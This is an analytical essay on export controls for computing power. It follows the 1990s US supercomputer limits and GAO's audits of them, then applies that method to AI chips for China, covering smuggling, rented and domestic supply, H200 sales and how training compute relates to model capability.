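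Other minimum performance levels depended on how soon the results were needed. One submarine design program took 10 to 20 hours per run on the 21,125-Mtops Cray, a leading supercomputer, and engineers had to run it at least 2,000 times, which would take roughly two to five years on one machine. On a 4,200-Mtops computer, the same work would take 11 to 23 years if speed were proportional to the rating. A country could in principle wait for a submarine design, though probably not that long. A program that detects incoming missiles, however, has to produce its results before the missile arrives.

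Codebreaking had been one of the main Cold War reasons for the controls, but the study dropped it. Trying every possible key is easy to divide among many cheap computers, because each can work independently. Nuclear weapons, the other traditional reason, were less clear-cut. A basic bomb could be designed without a computer, and more advanced designs took at least 1,500 Mtops, which was already below the level that could be controlled. But designers also needed nuclear test data, which mattered more than the computer.

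More than two-thirds of the conventional weapons programs with usable data could run on computers below the lower edge. The more demanding uses clustered around 7,000 and 10,000 Mtops, so a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would give up very few uses that were not already lost. The lower edge would soon rise and close this gap, so the study recommended that the government repeat the exercise at least once a year.

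In January 1996 the US government raised the limits. Civilian buyers in China could get computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a license, while military buyers needed a license for anything above 2,000. GAO found that American companies had exported 77 computers above 2,000 Mtops to China by September 1997, all without individual licenses.

### What the auditors found

GAO objected to how the study had assessed both the controllability of computers and their military uses. The study presented no data to support calling computers uncontrollable. It put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from about 200 to several thousand, and it never estimated what tracking would cost. The military uses it examined were all American. The Commerce and Defense Departments had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with the machines, but Goodman told the auditors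 that the government did not collect the data systematically enough to make one.

The government had not done a threat assessment either. A former official said the Defense Department had not done one because nobody had assigned it the task. Officials also could not explain why they had set the threshold at 2,000 Mtops for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia, when the study had said that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. A second GAO report issued the same day, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), found that the government had identified how particular countries might use the computers, and at what performance levels, only for nuclear weapons.

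That exception came from the Energy Department, which finished its study in June 1998, more than two years after the limits had gone up. It concluded that China's nuclear program stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned all tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops range than before, because they had just tested weapons and now had the data. Personal computers were adequate for a country starting from nothing. This fits reasonably well with what Goodman and colleagues had said about bombs, but a single minimum for "nuclear weapons" can hide how much more useful the same machine could be to a country with test results and an arsenal to improve than to a beginner.

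The Commerce Department replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War". It argued that many military calculations ran well enough on computers whose export nobody could control, and that computing power was secondary for many of the rest. GAO asked for the research behind this argument and received only the 1995 study. The Defense Department said that it had considered the risks in 1995 and that the study was just one of many sources, but it gave GAO no new documents showing how it had considered those risks.

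Commerce and GAO also meant different things by "available". GAO counted computers that a country could get without restriction from outside the United States, and found hardly any above 2,000 Mtops. As far as US officials could confirm, China's own machines ran at around 2,500 Mtops. Commerce counted the whole world market, including American computers resold by dealers and second owners. By that standard, its Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) could say that the 1995 forecast of wide availability above 2,000 Mtops had come true. Both sides could be right about the facts, but they disagreed about whether American machines getting past a limit were a reason to give it up or to enforce it better.

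Goodman and Wolcott had by then repeated the exercise with a new colleague, Patrick Homer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), they judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country would effectively pursue, and that depended on a computer whose export could still be controlled. GAO noted that they also suggested officials judge each computer by the highest performance an owner could upgrade it to, which would bring some "uncontrollable" machines back under control.

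The government raised the limits again in July 1999. In testimony also titled *Export Controls*, GAO said it could not assess the justification for the change because officials had not clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". In its next report, *Export Controls* (2000), GAO called the whole system ineffective because a country could link many weaker, uncontrolled computers into a cluster and get more power than the limit allowed. GAO later described Mtops, the unit used to set the limits, as "outdated and invalid".

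Goodman and colleagues had anticipated much of this. Two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on the same problem, depending on their memory and the links between processors. In one experiment they cited, researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 linked workstations with a combined rating of about 640 Mtops. A single Cray processor rated at 500 Mtops was still four times as fast. Goodman and colleagues therefore mostly left clusters out when they set the lower edge. They recommended a test that would also account for memory, link speed, physical size and several other features, but did not work out a formula.

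In January 2001 the president raised the export limits again, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the increase inadequately justified. In his report, the president acknowledged that clusters were spreading computing power, but he did not cover all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new levels. IT World Canada reported that GAO made a similar complaint about a later increase. Forecasts of what buyers could get anyway had by then proved too high as well as too low. Officials had expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to become widely available, but only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a system.

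### Trying the method on AI chips

An official could begin a similar assessment today in much the same way. BIS has already listed the uses it fears, and the official could again ask what else each use requires. Just as a stealth aircraft needed composite materials, a cyberattack needs people who know the target network and what to do once they are inside. If a Chinese program lacks such things, more chips will not help it much.

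The minimum computing power an application needs is harder to identify for AI-assisted hacking than it was for the applications assessed in the 1990s. In 1995, someone who ran a particular program for modeling sound in shallow water could say how much computing power it needed. AI-assisted hacking has no comparable program. A general-purpose model finds flaws in software with the same parameters it uses to write business letters, and each new model may be somewhat better at finding them than the last. An official therefore has to decide how much help with hacking is acceptable before considering a limit on computing power.

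Weather forecasting had already raised a smaller version of this problem. A global forecast at 120-kilometer resolution needed about 200 Mtops, a military forecast at 45 kilometers needed over 10,000, and finer forecasts needed still more. The study listed each version as a separate use. An analyst could do something similar for AI by choosing a test, setting a passing score, and finding the smallest training run that has produced a model that passes. This would give an actual number, but only for abilities that some existing model has, and the government is at least as worried about abilities that no model has yet.

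The number would also go out of date. Goodman and colleagues knew that better algorithms lower a program's computing requirements, and suspected that scientists with poor computers might be especially good at finding them. Still, they thought methods changed more slowly than hardware, and suggested that the list of uses might not need checking every year. Following that advice for AI would be risky. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given ability halves each year. A use that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years, and a limit that seemed low enough to prevent it at the start would no longer do so.

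A finished AI model is also easier to pass on than the ability to design a submarine. The US Navy classified its acoustic software so that a rival with the right computer would still lack the program. But anyone can download the published weights of a Qwen model and needs only enough chips to run it. The method would therefore need at least two minimum levels of computing power for each use, one for training a model and one for running as many copies as the job requires. An organization with too few chips to train a model might easily have enough to run the copies it needs.

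In 1995 a cluster was often a poor substitute for a supercomputer. The biggest change since then is that developers now design training runs for clusters from the start, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. So knowing the most powerful chip a Chinese buyer can get helps officials rather little in judging what that buyer could do. The number of chips and how long they can run matter more.

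If an ability requires a training run of 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 H200s would finish the run about five and a half months sooner than 10,000 H20s. A limit that allowed the H20 but not the H200 would delay the model by that long but wouldn't prevent it. If the buyer could get 100,000 H20s and keep them working together as efficiently, the run would take under three weeks. Whether a per-chip limit denies this use therefore depends on how many chips the buyer can get and how soon it needs the model. BIS's remote access rule tries to account for quantity by counting aggregate TPP, which suits the problem better than rating a single machine, but the count doesn't cover chips the buyer already owns in its own country.

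The 1990s dispute over availability applies to AI chips almost unchanged. Under GAO's definition, the lower edge for AI chips would depend on Huawei and other makers outside US control. Under Commerce's, it would also depend on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or rented abroad. The two definitions could give very different answers, and the answer under Commerce's depends partly on the rules themselves, since the new license requirement for large rentals makes rented chips easier to control, at least on paper. It is less clear whether officials can find out what the data centers are being used for. In 1998 GAO noted that inspectors could confirm where a supercomputer was but not what it was doing, and Energy Department laboratory officials said its use was easy to conceal.

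The method still works for computers that have to fit inside something. Almost every field use that Goodman and colleagues examined, such as processing radar signals aboard an aircraft, needed at least 7,000 Mtops, and linked workstations were too heavy and used too much power to substitute. The same limits apply to drones and missiles now. Their designers can't make up for a weak processor by renting 10,000 others, so it makes sense to ask what the least capable adequate processor is and whether China can already make it. The method also works for much of the physics behind nuclear weapons, because there is a specific program to run and the Energy Department has people who know what it needs. BIS stressed these uses in 2022, but it has since worried more about general-purpose models. To assess those, an official would have to start from the total supply of chips and work out what a developer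 could train and run with them.

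## Estimates of how much computing power China would gain

No reliable public count of China's AI chips exists, so analysts estimate the total from company accounts, customs records, indictments and news reports. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, is one of the most complete attempts. It adds up chips that Chinese companies bought legally from abroad, chips smuggled into China, chips made in China, and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

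The H20 and H800 differ too much in speed to compare by number of chips, so ChinaTalk converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. An H200 counts as 1 and an H20 as 0.15. Chinese buyers got roughly 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, or about 224,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than twice the computing power of the 116,000 H800s they also got.

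| Source of supply | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the world's leading chip designers had sold. The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable part of the estimate, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

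Like TPP, the unit measures only arithmetic, so it understates how useful the H20 is for serving users. It probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. On paper, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip, is worth 0.77 of an H100. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60 percent as well as an H100. At 60 percent, the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be worth 390,000 H100s instead of about 500,000. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

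In a companion article, a second ChinaTalk writer took the opposite approach, estimating how much computing power China's AI companies need for their workloads, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, which makes the match mildly reassuring, but the second writer acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

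### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, gives a higher estimate of smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, based on the blended results of two methods.

The first method starts with public allegations of smuggling, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists catch between 10 and 80 percent, most likely about a quarter. That guess was based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The middle estimate was 530,000. Without the initial reduction, a detection rate of a quarter would have given about 1.2 million.

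Epoch AI reached its second estimate, 700,000 chips, by multiplying the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but sales per dealer could range from a couple of hundred chips to 12,000.

Two cases make up most of the allegations. In one, American prosecutors say that employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company. The indictment traces $510 million worth to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found about 86,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia is still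 investigating. Huang also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

A single case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro news. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are worth around 2.5 H100s each. For 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2025 assessment that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips.

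Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article from December 4, uses trade records to argue for a much larger flow. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap is innocent, because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the United States does not restrict. But the goods arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000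 a unit, about the price of a server full of Nvidia's best chips and far more than that of an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

They also say that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of over 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Based on the published power ratings of Nvidia's servers, that would be about 1.2 million H200s, or 800,000 Blackwell B300s, which have as much computing power as about 2 million H100s. Either amount is well above Epoch AI's middle estimate, though Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025.

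The trade figures alone don't account for 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, and if each holds eight B300s, they draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest must come from earlier years or from SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, and offer the details to subscribers. SemiAnalysis's business is selling this kind of supply chain data, and a striking estimate helps advertise it. The company may well know more than anyone else outside the industry, but outsiders can't check its estimate.

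### Rented chips

The largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count is the computing power that Chinese firms rent outside China. ChinaTalk began with known projects, chiefly a site in Johor, Malaysia, where ByteDance uses chips in data centers run by the American company Oracle. It added Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and allowances for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then multiplied the total to account for unreported rentals. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms.

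*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud companies own, minus what American AI laboratories rent from them. This is the most that could be available to Chinese customers, and the essay concludes that nobody knows the true amount.

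Chinese developers may struggle to use rented chips for large training runs because the chips are scattered among many sites. ChinaTalk says they probably can't, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that reason seems doubtful, since the engineers don't have to be in the same country as the chips. BIS's November rule may also reduce the total computing power available to rent, since operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues.

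### What Huawei can make

Huawei accounts for a little over three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire recounts that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000.

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. A finished AI chip combines one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but could get memory for only a fraction of them. Many of the dies also came from outside China. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, apparently without knowing they were for Huawei. Huawei's output in 2025 therefore isn't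 a very good guide to what China could make alone.

Forecasts for 2026 vary even more. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a more powerful chip. McGuire's middle case was one million chips, and the high case, which was deliberately generous, was two million.

In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch one version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). McGuire had not expected Huawei to have a chip that could match an H200 before the fourth quarter of 2027. If the 960DT performs as Huawei originally planned for the 960, Huawei would have one nine months earlier than he expected. But Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei also admitted it can't make enough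 chips to meet demand.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews (*Глава Huawei*, 2026). This lead is less impressive because Nvidia had been selling very little there.

### From 890,000 H200s to three million

In January 2026, BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, capped at half of American purchases. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (CNAS, 2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, 85 percent of them (1.7 million) to American customers, so China could buy 850,000. Applying the same cap to AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 41,000 more, for a total of almost 900,000. If BIS licensed every chip that qualifies, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million.

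CNAS called this roughly twice what China would make in 2026. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put the cap at 787,000 to a million H200s, but described the upper figure as about four times Chinese output. Both estimates use nearly the same number of H200s, so most of the difference comes from their forecasts of Huawei's output.

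CNAS estimated that China's domestic chip output would be equivalent to 390,000 H200s, the average of forecasts from SemiAnalysis (about 227,000) and Bloomberg (about 553,000). The Institute for Progress's ratio implies output of about 250,000. CNAS's 890,000 chips would be 3.9 times domestic output using SemiAnalysis's forecast alone, and 1.6 times using Bloomberg's alone.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also uses a figure of 890,000 chips and says they would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That percentage is correct only if the baseline is below the equivalent of about 356,000 H200s, which is roughly a year of Chinese production. The same 890,000 chips would add about 31 percent to everything in ChinaTalk's count, or 49 percent if rented chips are left out. Both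 ways of measuring are legitimate, but "over 250 percent" does not mean that Chinese developers would have three and a half times as much computing power to work with.

McGuire's figure is much higher, at three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. McGuire wrote in December 2025, before there was a cap, and the three million is an assumption about how much of its production Nvidia would send to China. Those chips would have provided about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. China had provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, so the assumption was not extreme. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. McGuire concluded that three million would give China more computing power in a year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

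| Estimate | H200s for China | Where the number comes from | Chinese output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 890,000 | BIS's cap | Below 356,000 H200-equivalents (implied) |
| CNAS | Almost 900,000 | BIS's cap | 390,000 H200-equivalents |
| Institute for Progress | 787,000 to 1 million | BIS's cap | About 250,000 H200-equivalents (implied) |
| McGuire | 3 million | An assumption made before the cap | 1 million Huawei chips, not converted |

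IAPS also estimated that DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. With 280,000, by its estimate, DeepSeek would match the computing power that Colossus 2, a data center owned by the American company xAI, had in March 2026.

### How a lead of 21 times becomes 1.2

The most elaborate forecast, and probably the most quoted, came from the Institute for Progress a month before the cap. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. With unrestricted H200 sales, the lead would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. (Hopper is Nvidia's name for the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.)

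The lead is estimated at 21 times if American developers keep training and running their models with 8-bit numbers, and 49 times if they learn to use 4-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and the B300 does so three times as fast as with 8-bit numbers. Hopper and Ascend chips can't calculate with 4-bit numbers. When Khan and colleagues wrote, no developer was known to have trained a leading model in a way that used the full 4-bit speed.

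The results for H200 sales also depend on whether computing power is measured in 8 bits or 4 bits. In 8 bits, the American lead falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 times (the paper's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2). In 4 bits, it falls to between 2.1 and 6.7 times. Within each range, the result depends on how much Chinese companies would spend. Khan and colleagues took their spending figures from an earlier model of Blackwell sales, reduced what the money would buy by 30 percent because H200s are worse value, and allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies.

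The 30 percent reduction and the claim that an H200 training cluster costs about 50 percent more come from the same calculation. A server with eight B300s does 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, and one with eight H200s does 16 quadrillion, so a buyer needs 2.25 H200 servers to match it. Khan and colleagues used rental prices as a stand-in for purchase prices, $41.24 an hour for the B300 server and $22.58 for the H200 server. The steps are roughly these:

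- The servers cost 1.23 times as much. They are 71 percent of a cluster's total cost.
- The links between servers cost 2.25 times as much, because there are 2.25 times as many servers. They are 19 percent.
- Electricity costs 1.52 times as much. It is 10 percent.

Weighting the three gives 1.45, which Khan and colleagues round to a 50 percent premium. The premium is fairly sensitive to rental prices and also depends on 8-bit training. They used about $2.82 an hour for each H200, but the institute's March report gives a median of about $4.00 at the end of 2025. If American developers could use the full 4-bit speed, an H200 cluster would deliver only about a fifth as much computing for the money.

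H200 sales account for only part of the fall from 21 to 4 or less. Khan and colleagues assume no smuggling in the starting figure, but in the scenarios with H200 sales they assume that China also smuggles in some Blackwells. In some scenarios, making H200s for China also takes factory capacity away from Blackwells for American customers. The March report estimated that when memory is the bottleneck, every 100,000 new H200s for China delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, so the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. Selling the 700,000 H200s Nvidia reportedly already had in stock would not cause this delay.

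The lowest estimates of the US lead also depend on China getting a great many chips. If the United States makes 21 units of computing power for every unit China makes, China would need about 15 more units from abroad to cut the lead to 1.3 times. If a unit is 250,000 H200s, as the March report implies, that is nearly 3.8 million chips, more than four times the cap. By the same simple arithmetic, 890,000 H200s would leave a lead of 4.6 times at 8-bit precision and nearly 11 times at 4-bit precision.

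### What arrived in 2026

Far fewer chips reached China than any of these forecasts allowed for. In July 2026 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but that Beijing wanted the rest kept off the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers. The companies could send chips to Hong Kong, but it doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

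In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 chips. That is plausible if most of the ten or so approved companies got 10,000 each. But at that price, 600,000 chips would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded those sales as revenue, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

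If the estimate of 89,000 chips is about right, China got a tenth of what the cap allowed. In the simple version of the Institute for Progress model, that many chips would reduce the American lead in computing power from 21 times to about 15.5 times. The sales were a small part of Nvidia's business, which took in $107.6 billion from data centers that quarter.

The forecasters had mostly considered what Washington would permit. CNAS warned that Beijing was telling companies not to buy H200s "unless necessary", but it had no way to quantify the effect. The chips in Hong Kong could still cross the border if Beijing reversed its position, though they would matter less than they would have in January because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI.

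### Do American chips add to Chinese supply or replace it?

How much computing power China would gain depends on what the H200s replace as well as how many it gets. Suppose Tencent gets 10,000. If it had no other way to get more computing power, it gains all 10,000. If it would otherwise have bought Ascend chips with the computing power of 4,000 H200s, and nobody else buys those Ascends, China gains the equivalent of 6,000. If Tencent uses the H200s to replace 10,000 it was renting in Malaysia, it gains very little apart from convenience and protection against future US rules. CNAS and McGuire compare the H200s with China's own production, and neither subtracts rented or smuggled chips that a legal supply might replace.

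The argument has mostly been about Huawei. Khan and colleagues maintain that American chips would add to China's supply almost one for one, because shortages of memory and manufacturing tools limit Huawei's output and it can already sell every chip it makes. If Tencent bought H200s, they argue, Huawei would sell its Ascends to someone else, and Beijing would ensure this by requiring state bodies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei admitted in September that it can't keep up with demand, which supports their claim that it can sell all its chips.

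Nvidia takes a longer-term view. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recounts that Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Huang also argued before the Senate that the world's AI should run on American technology. Huawei's chips are in short supply, and their software is unreliable. If China's best engineers can't get Nvidia chips, they have to use Huawei's Ascend chips and help find and fix the faults, and Huawei gets the money they would have paid Nvidia. On this view, selling H200s slows Huawei down even if Huawei loses no sales this year.

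Khan and colleagues accept that a complete ban could push Beijing to send more of Huawei's chips to expert users such as DeepSeek, who would do the most to improve the software. But they think Beijing is already doing this and will continue whatever Washington decides. They add that better software is of little use to a company that can't make enough chips. McGuire likewise estimates that even if Huawei multiplied its production by a hundred, it would make less than half as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027.

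Beijing's blocking of H200 imports weakens the arguments on both sides. It has kept hundreds of thousands of the chips out of a country that is short of them, which it would have little reason to do if imports took nothing from Huawei. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a bargaining tactic, but that is harder to believe after most of a year. Beijing seems to think, as Nvidia does, that American chips would weaken Huawei in the long run. But a government willing to block imports to protect Huawei won't let Nvidia keep the market anyway, which undercuts Nvidia's case. Beijing will probably admit American chips where Huawei can't meet the need, and those are the chips that add most to China's supply.

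For the next year or two, the evidence favors Khan and colleagues' view of Huawei's sales. As long as the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production, an H200 that enters China doesn't stop Huawei from making or selling an Ascend. This would change if Chinese companies learned to make enough of this memory. CNAS warns that Chinese chip output could then be much higher than its estimate, and H200s and Ascends would compete for the same customers.

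### Who gets the chips, and for what

A national total also doesn't show how the chips are divided among companies. At the 40 percent of peak speed used earlier, a company with 100,000 H200s in one data center could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If ten companies had 10,000 each and didn't share them, each would need about 290 days. Smuggled chips, which Nvidia won't repair, are probably the most scattered, since many dealers sell a few dozen or a few hundred at a time.

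A sales record also doesn't show who is using a chip a year later. CNAS points out that a buyer in China can pass chips on or let others use them over a network, and that exporters would be relying on Chinese cloud companies to report customers whom their own government might want to protect. It suggests requiring chips to report their location, and says Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that could begin to do this. Location reports might reveal that a chip had moved to a military site, but not that a military contractor was using a chip that had never left Alibaba's data center. They also wouldn't reveal what the chip was running, which was also a problem with the supercomputers of the 1990s.

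## How far more computing power makes models more capable

A cluster of 10,000 H200s could finish a training run of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the time 10,000 H20s need for one of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers can predict fairly well how the larger run would change a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. They have much more difficulty predicting how the run would affect a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software.

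### From chips to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. At each point it gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text isn't fully predictable.

In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory fitted a formula that still goes by the name of their test model, Chinchilla:

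L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss cannot fall below 1.69 however much a model is trained, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The constants were fitted to models and text from 2022, so a developer today would get different ones.

A developer with a fixed FLOP budget has to trade model size against the amount of training data. The 2020 team had recommended using most of any increase in FLOP to enlarge the model, but Hoffmann's team found that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this correction alone made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale.

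With the best split, the formula gives a loss of about 1.85 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 1.81 for a run 6.7 times as large. A loss of 1.85 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 6.3 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 1.81 to a choice among 6.1. The larger run reduces the part of the loss above the floor by a quarter, and reducing what remains by a quarter would require another 6.7-fold increase in computation.

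Developers now deliberately depart from the Chinchilla split. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as the formula would suggest for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. A company with plenty of training chips can therefore use them to reduce its inference costs.

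### From loss to skill

Small improvements, such as a drop from 6.3 choices to 6.1, can add up over a long task. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will succeed in about 8 percent of its attempts. At 98 percent per step it will succeed in about 36 percent, and at 99 percent in about 60 percent. Knowing a model's loss isn't enough to predict which of these success rates it will have, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it irrelevant to the job.

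Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show that computing power and capability are only loosely connected. Kaplan (2026) released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to OpenAI, which had released its own two weeks earlier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 set out the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

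| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, so these values aren't comparable with those from the Chinchilla formula. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, all with a loss of 0.279, scored 130, 133 and 140.5.

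Loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Gains on measures of capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers don't agree on why.

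Average scores across many tests rise more steadily with computing power than scores on single skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by assuming that scores on each test follow an S-curve as capability rises. The same improvement in capability can raise a score a lot in the middle of the curve, but barely changes it when the test is far too hard for the model or the score is already near the top. The underlying capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training FLOP. A training run 6.7 times as large adds about 0.32 units on this scale, the same as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

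That estimate is a useful guide to how much better the H200 model would be overall. Its slope comes from three families of Llama models, made by the American company Meta, and using one family at a time gives 0.23 to 0.38 units. The estimate doesn't help much with the official list of dangers, because an official who fears cyberattacks needs to know where a model is on the S-curve for cyberattacks.

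### Other ways to spend the chips

The difference between GPT-4o and o3 comes largely from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the model's attempts, as with mathematics or code. Epoch AI found that after the first models trained this way came out in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

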